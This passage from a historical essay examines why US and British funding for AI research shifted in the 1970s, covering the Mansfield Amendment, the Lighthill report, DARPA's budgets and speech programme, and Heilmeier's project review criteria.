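The strict wording lasted less than eleven months. A new test became law on 7 October 1970 in section 204 of the U.S. Congress' *Public Law 91-441* (1970), which authorised military spending for the following fiscal year.

| | Section 203 (November 1969) | Section 204 (October 1970) |
|---|---|---|
| Required relationship | "Direct and apparent" | "Potential" |
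| Related to what | A specific military function or operation | A military function or operation |
| Who decides | The section does not say | The Secretary of Defense |
| Money covered | Funds authorised by that Act, for fiscal year 1970 | Defense Department funds authorised by that or any other Act |

Almost any computer research has a potential relationship to some military function, and the new law let the head of the department that wanted to fund the work decide whether it qualified. Section 204 was mild compared with the severe rule Congress had replaced, but the earlier rule covered only one year's money, while section 204 had no end date.

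The next section of the 1970 law called for more government support for basic research, with a larger share through the NSF, which shows that Congress did not want to shrink science. A physicist with other sponsors might only have had to change funders. AI laboratories were worse off because they relied on large military contracts, and the NSF had little history of supporting their kind of work. The National Research Council reports that the amendment did lead the Defense Department to transfer several of its basic research programmes in computer science to the NSF.

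The statutes also support the National Research Council's date of 1969 for the restriction. Haigh dates it to 1973 without naming an Act, and associates it with ARPA's renaming as DARPA, which happened in 1972. Skinner gives 1970, probably because the 1969 Act authorised spending for fiscal year 1970. The strict test had ended more than two years before the Lighthill report appeared in 1973. The law therefore cannot have been a response to Lighthill's criticism of AI, and whatever happened in 1973 or 1974 was not an immediate result of it.

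### What an ARPA manager now had to justify

Those who blame funding shocks can reply, with good evidence, that the law mattered more for how it changed officials' behaviour than for its wording. According to *Department of Defense R&D in the University*, the military departments reviewed all their current research projects in fiscal year 1970 and stressed the need to define each one's military relevance more carefully. In April 1970 Mansfield asked the head of the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, to review how the Defense Department was applying section 203. This led to GAO's report *Implementation Of 1970 Defense Procurement Authorization Act*. Five years later GAO auditors were still examining the agency's internal accounts and finding minor faults.

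Before 1969, an ARPA manager who wanted to fund a researcher mainly had to believe that the researcher was good. Afterwards, the manager had to justify each project in writing, giving its military purpose and the results expected by certain dates. At hearings in the 1970s, members of Congress regularly asked when a piece of research would end. ARPA reclassified some projects from basic research to "exploratory development", a budget category that sounded more practical. It also replaced multiyear grants with annual ones subject to regular review.

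The change affected how researchers wrote funding proposals. Patrick Winston, who took over MIT's AI laboratory in 1972, recalled that proposals could no longer just promise to "continue to work on" a subject, but had to name something the laboratory would test or bring to a measurable level of performance. Studying reasoning was not enough, he said, because "you had to talk about how it might be applied to ship maintenance". Winston got the job because Minsky and his co-director, Seymour Papert, disliked writing detailed proposals so much that they resigned.

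Some managers used the new rules to protect basic research. George Heilmeier, who became DARPA's director in 1975, offered AI researchers a set of military problems, such as reading Morse code and interpreting sonar signals. He told them that if some of them took these on, "I can justify more fundamental work in AI". Feigenbaum and his colleague Penny Nii chose sonar. Their program combined many kinds of evidence about the movements of Soviet naval vessels. In writing it, they also advanced AI by developing an early version of the "blackboard" design, in which separate parts of a program share their partial conclusions in a common store.

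Congress caused only part of the extra paperwork. More universities were doing AI research by then, and managers could not fairly divide the money through telephone calls among old friends. ARPA had also begun to tighten its control before the law passed. Its separate budget line for "intelligent systems" dates from fiscal year 1969, which ended more than four months before section 203 became law. The National Research Council dates the closer scrutiny to the creation of a formal AI programme under Lawrence Roberts, who became head of the computing office in 1969. It says the amendment then reinforced this shift.

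### The proposed chain of causes

On this account, the Vietnam War turned many voters and members of Congress against military research in universities. Congress demanded military relevance, and ARPA's managers, who now had to defend every project, redirected or dropped open-ended work. The Lighthill report then gave American officials another reason for doubt, and the Defense Department set up a panel to assess its own AI programme. The laboratories had no other comparable funder, so work that DARPA dropped often stopped.

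Shakey, a mobile robot at SRI, required its builders to combine planning, vision and language in a single machine. DARPA ended its support, although the project's work on planning and vision had a lasting influence. Nils Nilsson, who led the work, said that for such long-term research the agency "was the only game in town". He recalled that officials thought robots too remote to be useful and too frightening to explain to members of Congress, who wanted people to stay in control. His group reused much of the software in a project to advise apprentice technicians on repairs, with the technician doing the physical work instead of a robot. When DARPA insisted that this project concentrate on command and control, Nilsson resigned as its head.

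Nilsson says DARPA cut work that was still advancing, as the funding-shock explanation predicts. But he was defending his own project, and the National Research Council attributes the shift of money away from robotics to the Lighthill report and the American panel, which both raised doubts about AI itself. The decision to drop Shakey was therefore partly a judgement, fair or not, of the research.

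DARPA also stopped funding Douglas Engelbart's SRI group, which had invented the computer mouse and an early system for editing documents on screen. The group was not doing AI, and its inventions worked, which suggests that AI's broken promises were not the only reason for DARPA's impatience. However, Skinner also mentions personal and professional reasons for Engelbart's loss of support, and one case cannot show whether AI suffered more than neighbouring fields.

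Few historians of the period make the strongest version of the argument, that the Mansfield Amendment cut off AI's money. Skinner titles a chapter on these events a "crisis in research funding" but concludes that researchers faced "not less money, but rather slower money", because grants took longer to win and required more reporting. The National Research Council links the law to a swift decline in some of the military's support for basic research, but finds that ARPA's payments to the leading AI laboratories did not "diminish much". Haigh writes in Communications of the ACM that the money came with more conditions, and he doubts that there was a winter.

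Section 203 does not contain the phrase "mission-oriented direct research, rather than basic undirected research", although some popular accounts report that the amendment required DARPA to fund research on those terms. The phrase comes from a 1982 work by James Fleck, and the National Research Council quotes it to describe what followed the Lighthill report and the American panel. That description is also disputed, as the AI researcher Saul Amarel maintained that Lighthill's report "didn't affect this country".

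Researchers recalled the new burdens vividly, but their recollections are weaker evidence about the amount of money. They come mostly from the heads of the favoured laboratories, who had the most freedom to lose. McCarthy remembered ARPA becoming more short-sighted in about 1970, with officials asking what he could do for them in the next two years. But he also said that the work ARPA supported changed much less than its official doctrines, and that the researchers it funded were a more stable group than its officials.

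The timing is also awkward. Fikes and Garvey write that researchers remained largely free of pressure to produce immediate applications for the first 10 to 15 years after 1962, which would mean that this freedom ended between 1972 and 1977. A law passed in 1969 and relaxed in 1970 could have had such a delayed effect, because officials needed time to rewrite programmes and let existing contracts run out. But the longer the delay, the more likely it is that other causes contributed, including disappointment with the research.

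### Moravec and the escalating promises

Hans Moravec, a roboticist who was a graduate student at Stanford's AI laboratory in the 1970s, blamed his colleagues. He told Daniel Crevier, who published a history of AI in 1993, that many researchers had been caught in "a web of increasing exaggeration". Their first promises to DARPA were much too optimistic, and what they delivered fell well short. They felt they could not promise less in their next proposal, so they promised more. According to Moravec, some DARPA staff eventually lost patience and said that certain researchers would be "taught a lesson" by having contracts worth $2 million a year cut to almost nothing.

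The process he describes can make steady progress look like failure. Suppose a laboratory makes ten units of progress under every grant but promises 15 in its first proposal, 20 in its second and 25 in its third. The shortfall grows from five units to ten and then to 15, although the work has not slowed. If the methods are also approaching a technical limit, the shortfall grows faster.

A cut that looked like a funding shock could have been a delayed response to poor results. A manager who was already disappointed with a laboratory could cite the Mansfield Amendment or a new policy as the reason for ending its contract. Some delay was likely under ARPA's relaxed system, because managers who set few objectives had no regular occasion to notice that a laboratory had missed them. They could keep funding disappointing work for years, until an outside event made them look more closely.

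The law may have helped to create the problem Moravec describes. Researchers who got their money through a telephone call did not have to put ambitious promises in writing. Once proposals needed milestones, researchers had to write such promises down, and officials could judge the results against them. Minsky recalled DARPA officials threatening researchers with congressional scrutiny if they missed deadlines they had set for themselves. On this reading, the deadlines existed because of politicians, but researchers missed them because they were over-optimistic and their methods were limited.

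Heilmeier's complaint only partly fits this picture. He recalled that AI researchers were generously funded although he "couldn't tell what they were going to do". He objected to vague plans, whereas Moravec described promises specific enough that researchers could fail to keep them. Both problems could have existed, either in different laboratories or in the same laboratory before and after the rules changed.

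Moravec's story is also second-hand on its most important point, what DARPA officials intended. He did not work at DARPA, and he did not name the officials who wanted to teach researchers a lesson or the contracts they had in mind. What he says about proposals is more credible, because it reflects badly on his own field. The threat is hard to reconcile with the National Research Council's finding about the leading laboratories, which were the most likely to have contracts of that size. Some officials may well have wanted to cut those laboratories to almost nothing, but on that evidence DARPA mostly did not.

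## Britain: why the Lighthill report was written and what it changed

British funders, unlike DARPA, largely withdrew from basic AI research. In 1973 the Science Research Council (SRC), the main public funder of university science, published a sceptical review of the field by James Lighthill, an eminent scientist who criticised its methods. The Council's money for basic AI work soon dried up, according to Bushell, an archivist at the Royal Society. Britain supports the view that technical limits caused the loss of funding if Lighthill's criticism persuaded the Council, but it looks more like a funding shock if officials wanted to cut back for other reasons.

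Brian Flowers, the Council's chairman, asked Lighthill for the report, though some popular accounts say that Parliament commissioned it. Lighthill was professor of mathematics at Cambridge and an authority on fluid dynamics, with no background in AI. He finished in July 1972 after what he described as two months of reading and correspondence. Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, found from Lighthill's papers that Lighthill charged for 39 full days' work at £12.60 a day.

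### Automation, brain research and the bridge between them

Lighthill (1972), in *Artificial Intelligence*, sorted the field into three categories according to the purpose of the work.

| Category | Purpose | Examples | Lighthill's judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: advanced automation | To replace people in particular tasks | Reading print, recognising speech, translation, working out chemical structures | Respectable but disappointing; promising if tied to an application |
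| B: bridge activity, or "building robots" | To mimic human abilities and so supply ideas to A and C | Hand-eye robots, chess, general problem solvers | Failing, with no clear case for support |
| C: computer studies of the central nervous system | To explain how brains and minds work | Models of the visual cortex, memory and language use | Respectable but disappointing; promising if tied to biology and psychology |

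In this scheme, Lighthill used "robot" to mean any device that imitated human functions without doing a useful job, even if it had no body. He counted SHRDLU, Winograd's program about toy blocks, as one.

Lighthill gave combinatorial explosion as the general reason for the field's disappointments. He argued that general methods such as theorem proving had failed because of it, and that the programs that succeeded relied on detailed human knowledge of one subject. DENDRAL could infer the structure of a molecule because its developers had built in chemists' knowledge. The best chess programs played like good English county-club amateurs, and Lighthill gave most of the credit to the people who had devised the formulas for judging a position. He concluded that a general-purpose program was "as remote as ever". He thought research on automation would gain more from engineers who knew the application,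 and research on the brain from biologists and psychologists. He expected AI to split along these lines within 25 years.

Lighthill took SHRDLU seriously as a counterexample and praised Winograd's thesis at length. But the program needed a large computer and very sophisticated programming to hold a slow conversation about a tabletop. He expected that combinatorial explosion would prevent anyone from extending the same methods to a much wider subject.

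Most of this was a fair description of AI in 1972, but it does not explain why Lighthill rejected only the bridge. He also blamed the combinatorial explosion for failures in theorem proving and speech recognition, both of which he had classed as automation. His harshest remarks about wasted money concerned automation too. He said spending on the recognition of ordinary speech had been "wholly wasted" and considered machine translation the most notorious disappointment of all, yet he wanted automation research to continue.

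Lighthill judged the three kinds of research differently because he thought they served different purposes. Automation had users, and models of the brain belonged to an established science. Bridge research, as he defined it, had value only if it helped the other two. A funder who thought the general principles of intelligence were worth studying for their own sake could have accepted everything he wrote about the combinatorial explosion and kept funding bridge research.

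Peter Jackson, an AI researcher at McDonnell Douglas, later objected to how AI's successes were classified. He pointed out in *Reply to Lam* that anyone who counts an expert system's success as automation can no longer use it to defend mainstream AI. Lighthill, for example, credited DENDRAL to automation, while McCarthy thought it had always had a specifically AI character.

### What the Council wanted from the review

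Agar traces Lighthill's standard to a belief he held throughout his career, that the best research stays close to practical problems. In the early 1950s Lighthill delayed a founding paper on the noise of moving air for 16 months to rewrite it for aircraft engine designers. He later directed the Royal Aircraft Establishment, a government research centre, and told fellow applied mathematicians that a successful school needed contact with places where people were applying its work. AI research with no immediate user was likely to do badly by that standard.

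Agar also found that the SRC gave a "preliminary steer" to the supposedly independent review. Bushell connects this with the high cost of the American computers that Edinburgh and Sussex, the two main British centres, both wanted. The Council was worried about that cost and about whether AI was delivering what its researchers had promised.

The Council also had a more specific problem in Edinburgh. Donald Michie, a wartime codebreaker, had started an AI group there in 1963 and wanted to find the design principles of intelligent robots. In 1966 a large SRC grant helped him form a department with two scientists from Cambridge, the psychologist Richard Gregory and the chemist Christopher Longuet-Higgins, who were more interested in using computers to understand the mind. They soon fell out over the aims of AI and, Bushell reports, over administrative work and access to computers. Gregory left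 in 1970. The university reorganised the department into a school run by a steering committee, but the quarrels continued.

Howe (2007), in *Artificial Intelligence at Edinburgh University*, presents the review as the Council's reaction to this discord. Jim Howe took over Gregory's group and later headed the department, so he knew the people involved, though he was writing more than 30 years afterwards. His account fits Lighthill's statement that he had removed "all specific comments on British research work" from the published report. Readers could therefore argue about the state of AI worldwide, but they could not see what he had told the Council about the laboratories it funded.

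Lighthill's three categories may have come from Edinburgh. In a survey of British computing written for the Council in the mid-1960s, Michie had drawn the field as a dumbbell, with automation at one end, computer-based brain research at the other, and a "bridge" marked with a question mark between them. Agar thinks the two pictures are so alike that Lighthill must have taken his from Michie's, directly or indirectly.

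Michie (1990), in *Lighthill 17 years on*, maintained that the report was not the Council's at all, because Flowers had commissioned it personally and never referred it to the full Council. Michie had every reason to minimise the report's authority, and Lighthill plainly understood himself to be advising the Council. But the Council had meanwhile published a review by its own computing committee, in June 1972, which named machine intelligence as one of three long-range topics that deserved more support. Advisers who knew computing well looked at the same field in the same year and recommended spending more on it, so the technical facts did not force anyone to recommend a cut.

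Longuet-Higgins thought the committee's reasoning was poor and complained that it had grouped unrelated projects under "machine intelligence" only because none of them seemed to require the study of human thought. The Council had to choose between a weak case for expansion and a forceful case for cuts.

### The replies

The Council printed Lighthill's text with one long response and three shorter ones. Chilton Computing's *Lighthill Report*, part of an online archive of British computing, reproduces them in full.

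Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at Sussex, wrote the long response. He proposed that B should stand for "basic" research, which aimed to find the mechanisms that make intelligent behaviour possible, whether or not an animal or a factory used them. He anticipated McCarthy's point that AI researchers already knew about the combinatorial explosion, and he counted the search for good heuristics among their main scientific problems. Nobody could yet tell how much heuristics would achieve, so he called Lighthill's pessimism about large bodies of knowledge "almost an act of faith". He also thought Lighthill had the direction of influence backwards, since most new programming languages and concepts had come from basic research.

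Sutherland defended AI as a field, but he judged that much British work was about seven years behind the three leading American laboratories. He advised against spending a large sum such as £1 million at once because Britain had too few first-class researchers. He wanted the Council to send students to America, support capable individuals for five to seven years, and buy a PDP-10, the computer most American groups used. Michie rejected this low opinion of British work, but he also asked for a PDP-10.

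Michie compared an experimental robot to a wind tunnel. Engineers build wind tunnels to test theories of aerodynamics, and nobody would call a wind tunnel the link between aircraft design and the study of birds. He also complained that Lighthill had not consulted leading Americans, although American AI was at least 20 times the size of Britain's. Everyone on Agar's list of Lighthill's contacts did work in Britain. Another of Michie's complaints is less reliable. In 1973 he implied that Lighthill had visited Edinburgh without asking to see the robotics work, but in 1990 he wrote that Lighthill had asked to see the robot and had not wanted anyone to operate or explain it.

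Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist, basically agreed with Lighthill. He denied that AI deserved credit for many of the programming ideas its defenders claimed, some of which he had met in other fields in the 1950s and 1960s. He credited AI with one general principle, a theorem about searching with heuristics, but doubted there were many more to find. Even so, he did not recommend a general cut. He wrote that it would be "disastrous" to decide that AI was bad and should get no support, and equally disastrous to give it privileged access to money. The label "AI" covered too many different activities for a single policy to make sense.

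Longuet-Higgins's printed comment only partly supports Lighthill, although Bushell places him firmly on Lighthill's side. Longuet-Higgins agreed that AI's main value was what it could reveal about human thought, and he proposed the name "cognitive science" for that work. But he thought Lighthill was too interested in the brain's hardware, and he sympathised with Sutherland's case for basic research on problems that recur across the field.

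McCarthy made a similar objection from Stanford in his 1974 *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*. He wrote that the three categories left no place for AI's main scientific work, which was to study the structure of information and of problem solving independently of both applications and living creatures. He also answered one of Lighthill's best examples, that conventional engineering could already land an airliner more reliably than a pilot, without AI. McCarthy replied that the system worked because radio signals guided the aircraft to a straight, clear runway, and that a machine would need AI to land on an unmarked dirt strip that might have cows or potholes.

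### The turbulence exchange

In 1973 Lighthill debated Michie, McCarthy and Gregory at the Royal Institution in London, and the BBC televised the debate. McCarthy's *Lessons from the Lighthill Flap* (1990) describes an exchange that the broadcast left out. Lighthill had argued that bridge research would have produced more applications by then if it were any good. McCarthy answered that scientists had studied turbulence, the irregular motion of fluids, for 100 years without fully understanding it, which he expected to trouble Lighthill, an expert on fluids. Lighthill replied that it was time to give up on turbulence as well.

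McCarthy was recalling an argument he had lost 17 years earlier, and he got the year of the debate wrong. If he remembered Lighthill's reply correctly, it counts against the idea that Lighthill was merely prejudiced against AI, because Lighthill was willing to apply the same standard to his own subject. The reply also shows how demanding that standard was, since researchers carried on with turbulence and, by McCarthy's account, made considerable advances.

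### How far British AI shrank

According to a popular account, the Lighthill report led to the dismantling of AI research in Britain everywhere except Edinburgh, Sussex and Essex. Those are large exceptions, since Edinburgh and Sussex had been the two main centres before the report.

The histories of Edinburgh give staff numbers rather than annual grant totals. Edinburgh had been one of the world's leading centres, but in *A Short History of the Early Years of Artificial Intelligence at Edinburgh*, Williams, Galanos and Yang (2024) call the years after the report "a lean time" and count only four academic staff in the Department of Artificial Intelligence by 1979. Some of the apparent loss was movement between departments and universities. The university had created the department in 1974 from parts of the old school and had put Michie's group in a separate unit. Longuet-Higgins moved to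 Sussex the same year, and Rod Burstall and Gordon Plotkin left for Edinburgh's computer science group in 1979.

The reorganisation also had a local cause. Howe writes that the school's structure had failed to reduce tensions, so the university set up its own committee. In 1974, the committee recommended keeping AI research but ending the school.

Robotics suffered most directly. Michie dates the cancellation of FREDDY, a robot that could assemble a toy from a heap of parts, to February 1973. He dates the report's publication to two months later, but the text had already been circulating privately in government. Work continued for a time after the cancellation. Williams and colleagues date the second version of the robot to 1973–1976, and members of the team went on to develop RAPT, a language for describing assembly tasks to a robot.

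Other research at Edinburgh did well. David Warren developed a version of Prolog, a programming language based on logic, that strongly influenced Japan's Fifth Generation project. He and his colleagues wrote their compiler for the DECsystem-10, the new name for the PDP-10 that Michie and Sutherland had requested. Alan Bundy's group wrote a program that solved school mechanics problems written in English and used knowledge about the reasoning process itself to limit its search. Geoffrey Hinton, later a pioneer of neural networks, completed a thesis on computer vision under Longuet-Higgins in 1977. The department began teaching undergraduates in 1974–75 and had launched a joint degree with linguistics by 1982.

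These successes show that "dismantled" is too strong a word, but they don't measure what Britain lost. Michie wrote, without giving a count, that most of the AI scientists who lost their jobs and facilities found places abroad, and that the most gifted tended to leave first. He had also lost his own project and much of his influence, so his account is the most likely to make the damage look severe. The evidence best supports a funding collapse that hit robotics and shrank the largest centre but left researchers in logic and language able to work.

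Martin Lam, a former civil servant who had sat on a government research board, thought the report did more damage than its contents justified. In *Lighthill 17 years on*, Lam (1990) compared such boards to the jury on which he was serving. Members who did not know what to think were grateful to anyone with a strong opinion, and soon adopted it as a shared judgement. Lam wrote that most people in the scientific establishment had not read Lighthill's report but knew it was unfavourable to AI. Without it, he would have expected indecision and some rather random grants. On this account, the report led officials to lose confidence in the whole field, although it had recommended continuing much of the work.

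### Lighthill's defence and the return of money

In a letter of November 1982, which Agar quotes, Lighthill claimed that the changes following his report had "greatly helped AI work at Edinburgh to flourish". He said the university had been able to continue its main AI research while Michie "moved to the sidelines", and suggested that its principal would confirm this.

The claim is partly credible. The 1974 reorganisation separated people who could not work together, and the new department produced good research. But Lighthill was defending his own record, and he was replying to a letter sent just after a less favourable assessment. In October 1982 Needham and the mathematician Peter Swinnerton-Dyer reviewed British AI and recommended a "significant upgrading" of Edinburgh's staff and facilities. Needham had sided with Lighthill in 1973, so he was not an obvious advocate for the field. The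 new department may have been more harmonious than the old one, but with four academic staff it was too small.

Government funding returned in 1983 with the Alvey programme, which supported joint research by companies and universities. The department at Edinburgh grew from four academic staff to 15. Howe attributes the change of mood to practical successes, particularly expert systems, while Lam mainly credits the Japanese Fifth Generation project. Competition with Japan would explain the timing better, because the combinatorial explosion was no less of an obstacle to general-purpose programs in 1983 than it had been ten years earlier.

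Alvey's planners still avoided the term "artificial intelligence". The University of Manchester's *To every thing there is a season* (2018) describes how leading AI academics came up with "intelligent knowledge-based systems" so that Lighthill's review would not taint the new work. The label covered vision, speech, language and logic programming, much of which sponsors had known as AI. Michie thought the label had a drawback, because machine learning was hard to fit under it.

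### How well the criticism held up

Lam reviewed the report's forecasts in 1990 and judged that Lighthill had got more right than wrong. General systems for retrieving information were still disappointing, and no product could yet recognise continuous speech. Lighthill had been too gloomy about machine translation, which companies were selling by then, though mostly without using AI. He also didn't foresee that computer scientists would find uses for neural networks. He thought it unrealistic to expect general systems that could learn and handle a large body of knowledge in the twentieth century, but this central forecast was narrower than its reputation, since he declined to speculate about the twenty-first.

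Lam argued that the report could not have been a self-fulfilling prophecy because most AI research took place in countries where Lighthill had no influence. This is a good argument about the methods, which ran into similar difficulties where funders remained generous, but it does not address Michie's complaint about the harm to British researchers.

In *Re Lam*, the Cambridge computer scientist Karen Spärck Jones and Lam disagreed about how much to conclude from AI's slow progress. Spärck Jones calculated that Cambridge had about 25 times as many graduate students in biology as in AI, and thought it surprising that so few people in AI had achieved so much. Lam answered that molecular biology attracted students because it had delivered results. He also said that nobody could test whether British AI would have thrived without Lighthill's report.

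The Council's withdrawal from basic AI was a policy decision that owed more to Lighthill's view of what science is for, the price of American computers and a divided laboratory in Edinburgh than to the technical limits of AI. Lighthill had identified a real limit of general-purpose search, the combinatorial explosion, which gave officials a respectable technical reason for withdrawing. They could not have used his report so effectively if AI had been meeting its promises. But the limit also applied to the research he approved of, and the Council's own computing committee had recommended expansion.

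## United States in the 1970s: how much funding fell and whether there was a winter

DARPA, which still paid for most American AI research, budgeted about as much for it in fiscal year 1975 as in 1972. These budgets do not support the usual account that the US government followed Britain in cutting off AI research in about 1974. But inflation reduced what the money could buy, DARPA moved some of it to different kinds of work, and one of the four leading laboratories lost its best-known project.

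### DARPA's AI budget, 1971–1979

DARPA's directors gave Congress a breakdown of the agency's research spending each year, and Skinner reproduces the figures from the hearings. The table lists them in millions of dollars, unadjusted for inflation. "Intelligent systems" was DARPA's name for general AI research. Automatic programming meant getting computers to write software. Until 1976 the fiscal year began in July, so fiscal 1974 ran from July 1973 to June 1974.

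| Fiscal year | Intelligent systems | Speech | Images | Automatic programming | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 5.3 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.5 | 8.2 |
| 1972 | 6.0 | 3.5 | 2.3 | 2.5 | 14.3 |
| 1973 | 4.5 | 3.7 | 2.5 | 3.2 | 13.9 |
| 1974 (estimate) | 3.5 | 3.8 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 12.7 |
| 1975 (estimate) | 4.4 | 3.5 | 2.8 | 3.6 | 14.3 |
| 1976 | 8.0 | no line | 3.3 | no line | 11.3 |
| 1977 (estimate) | 9.1 | no line | 3.2 | no line | 12.3 |
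| 1978 (estimate) | 8.3 | no line | 3.2 | no line | 11.6 |
| 1979 (estimate) | 6.8 | no line | 3.4 | no line | 10.2 |

The 1971 total looks low partly because DARPA listed another $8.0 million that year under "completed projects", some of which may have been AI research. The total fell by 11% between 1972 and 1974, then returned to its 1972 level in 1975. US consumer prices rose by about a quarter between 1972 and 1975, so the 1975 budget could buy about a fifth less than the 1972 one. A laboratory director would have noticed that loss, but it was far from a collapse.

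General AI research did worse. DARPA's intelligent-systems budget fell by 41% in two years, from $6.0 million to $3.5 million, while its spending on speech, images and automatic programming rose slightly. Researchers who worked on general methods of reasoning might well remember 1974 as a winter, unlike those who worked on speech. The drop began in fiscal 1973, which started in July 1972, before the Lighthill report came out in 1973.

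From 1976, speech and automatic programming no longer have their own budget lines. The intelligent-systems budget grew by $3.6 million that year, almost exactly what DARPA had been spending on each of them, so officials may have merged one of the two into it. This makes the later totals hard to compare with the earlier ones, but DARPA still spent $8.0 million on intelligent systems in 1976, in the middle of the supposed winter.

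Skinner's figures also help test the effect of the Mansfield Amendment, the 1969 law that required military research to have a direct military purpose. DARPA's basic research budget for all kinds of information processing fell from nearly $20 million in fiscal 1969 to $16.2 million in 1971. (Another document Skinner cites puts the 1969 figure at $26 million, which would make the fall much steeper.) But Stephen Lukasik, DARPA's director in the early 1970s, told Congress that the agency had committed $19.6 million to intelligent systems over fiscal years 1969 to 1972. Subtracting the amounts for 1971 and 1972 leaves about $8.3 million for 1969 and 1970, or a little over $4 million a year. The budget for general AI research therefore rose after the law passed, even though the larger budget that contained it shrank.

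This counts against the mixed view, which holds that missed promises left AI unusually exposed to outside events. If that were right, the amendment should have hurt AI more than the neighbouring fields DARPA supported. DARPA's total budget reached its low point in fiscal 1973, when it fell by about 5% to just under $200 million, while the four AI lines fell by about 3%. The mixed view fits the cut to intelligent systems better, but most of that cut came after the strict version of the law had lapsed.

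These budgets give no breakdown by laboratory, but the National Research Council found that funding for Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford did not "diminish much", which fits the totals. SRI, which is not on that list, had committed itself heavily to robotics and suffered most when DARPA moved money out of that area. Skinner dates the end of support for its robot, Shakey, to 1974 or 1975. SRI later applied some of the work to industrial robots, but its robotics group did lose its funding in the way the popular story describes.

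### The speech programme

Lawrence Roberts, the head of DARPA's computing office, started a programme called Speech Understanding Research in 1971. Popular accounts of the first winter often describe it as a $3 million-a-year contract for speech research at Carnegie Mellon that DARPA cancelled in 1974, but both the description and the cancellation date are wrong.

Roberts began the programme against the advice of a National Academy of Sciences committee chaired by John R. Pierce, who had also led the ALPAC review of machine translation. According to Roberts, Pierce said it would be impossible to make a computer understand human speech. In 1969 Pierce had published a letter in an acoustics journal attacking the "mad scientist and untrustworthy engineers" who thought otherwise. Funders had abandoned machine translation after Pierce's earlier report, but Roberts ignored the warning about speech,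 committed $3 million a year for five years, and planned a second five-year programme. Evidently, DARPA was willing to fund work on a problem that a respected expert considered insoluble.

Roberts wanted a system that could handle 10,000 words spoken by anyone. His advisers, who included Allen Newell and J.C.R. Licklider, persuaded him to aim for 1,000 words on a restricted subject, spoken in a quiet room by a limited number of people. Five main groups shared the money: Carnegie Mellon, SRI, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, the System Development Corporation, and the engineering firm Bolt, Beranek and Newman.

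They demonstrated their systems five years later. Carnegie Mellon's researchers built HARPY, which came closest to the goals and may have exceeded them, and the HEARSAY programs. The second HEARSAY program used a "blackboard" like the one in Feigenbaum and Nii's sonar program. Bolt, Beranek and Newman showed a system called HWIM ("Hear What I Mean"). Nobody ever tested the system that SRI and the System Development Corporation had developed together.

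The dispute over whether the programme had failed was about the tests, whose details nobody had settled in advance. The target was a vocabulary of 1,000 words, but the difficulty also depends on how many of those words the grammar allows at each point in a sentence. A program that must choose among 30 possible words has a much easier task than one that must choose among all 1,000. When DARPA returned to large-scale speech research in 1984, it agreed on the tests with the researchers beforehand.

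Licklider, who ran DARPA's computing office again from 1974 to 1976, thought the project had met its main objectives but that this "wasn't enough to save it". He said it had not produced a conspicuously good device to demonstrate, and that the time was not yet right to push for a working system. He had helped set the target, so he had a reason to say the researchers had reached it. His explanation is still more plausible than simple failure, because it explains how managers could be disappointed with a programme whose best system had arguably met its target.

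DARPA put about $3.8 million into speech in fiscal 1974 and planned almost as much for 1975, which is hard to reconcile with a cancellation in 1974. The annual speech budget figures from 1971 to 1975 add up to $15.3 million, slightly more than the $15 million Roberts had promised. Skinner says DARPA stopped funding the programme in 1975, while the National Research Council dates the final demonstrations to about a year later. Both can be right if DARPA had allocated all the promised money by the middle of 1975 and the teams finished their work in 1976. The $3 million a year was for the whole programme, not for one university.

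DARPA therefore funded the speech programme for the full five years it had promised, then declined to fund a second round. This was a serious loss for the researchers, who had expected ten years of work, but a funder that decides against renewal after a final review has not necessarily lost faith in the field. George Heilmeier, DARPA's director when the programme ended, later joined Texas Instruments and hired some of the speech researchers who had lost their jobs.

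### The American Study Group and the Jasons

After the Lighthill report, the US Defense Department set up a panel, known as the American Study Group, that included some of the field's major researchers. Even so, the panel raised some of the same questions as Lighthill, according to the National Research Council. Its findings went to Heilmeier, then an assistant director in the Pentagon office that oversaw military research, and helped to turn DARPA away from robotics.

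In the summer of 1975, after taking over DARPA, Heilmeier asked for a second review of AI from the Jasons, a group of eminent academic scientists who spent their summers advising the Pentagon. They met in La Jolla, California, and consulted Minsky, Newell, McCarthy, Feigenbaum and other leaders of the field. Saul Amarel, an AI researcher and a Jason, helped write the report. The group, which Skinner calls "a packed jury", found that AI was worth supporting.

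Amarel later said that the Lighthill report "didn't affect this country". His statement carries some weight because he had helped to review the American programme for its main funder. But he was also defending his field, and he may have meant only that the British report did not change anyone's mind about the science. It could still have given sceptical officials a reason to ask for a review.

The Jasons' favourable report did not persuade Heilmeier to relax his demands. If he had been acting mainly on a belief that AI's methods had stalled, such a report from some of the country's best scientists should have made more difference. He might have discounted it because so many of the witnesses depended on DARPA for money. Even if he did, he was asking for evidence that the armed forces would use the results, which a review of the science could not supply.

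### What Heilmeier demanded

Heilmeier was an electronics researcher who had worked on flat-panel displays at RCA and invented the liquid crystal display. He directed DARPA from about the beginning of 1975 until the end of 1977, although Skinner says he stayed until 1979. In an interview with DARPA (2007), he recalled that some of his predecessors had stopped reading DARPA orders, the documents a director had to sign before the agency could fund a project. He read every one and sent back comments.

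Heilmeier said that some universities felt entitled to DARPA's money. One visitor told him that his job was to get them the money and not ask questions. Heilmeier replied that DARPA would fund good ideas wherever they came from but would not fund a university as such. This was nearly the opposite of Licklider's policy of choosing able people and leaving them alone, and it threatened the few laboratories that had done best under that policy. Skinner reports that researchers warned Heilmeier he would destroy their community, and that some told him he did not understand the field well enough to question them.

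Heilmeier and his staff reduced their questions to a standard list, which they called the Catechism. A researcher had to explain, without jargon:

- what the project was trying to do
- how people did it at present, and where current practice fell short
- what was new in the approach, and why it might succeed
- what difference success would make to national security
- what the risks were, and how the researcher planned to reduce them
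- how long it would take, what it would cost, and what the "midterm and final exams" would be

Most AI researchers could answer the questions about aims and methods. The question about national security was much harder for those studying general principles of reasoning, because they could often honestly say only that their work might matter in 20 years. The exams were also a problem, because a laboratory could agree to one and still argue with its sponsor about whether it had passed, as the dispute over HARPY showed.

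Heilmeier also chose six priorities for the agency, which he called "silver bullets", and presented them to the Secretary of Defense, James Schlesinger. Each was supposed to give the military a new ability, a tenfold improvement at the same price, or an existing ability for less money. The ones he later described included aircraft that radar could barely detect, better ways to find submarines, lasers in space, command systems that adapted to the commander, and a way to predict when armoured vehicles would break down. AI could help with several of these, but only as a component of a larger system.

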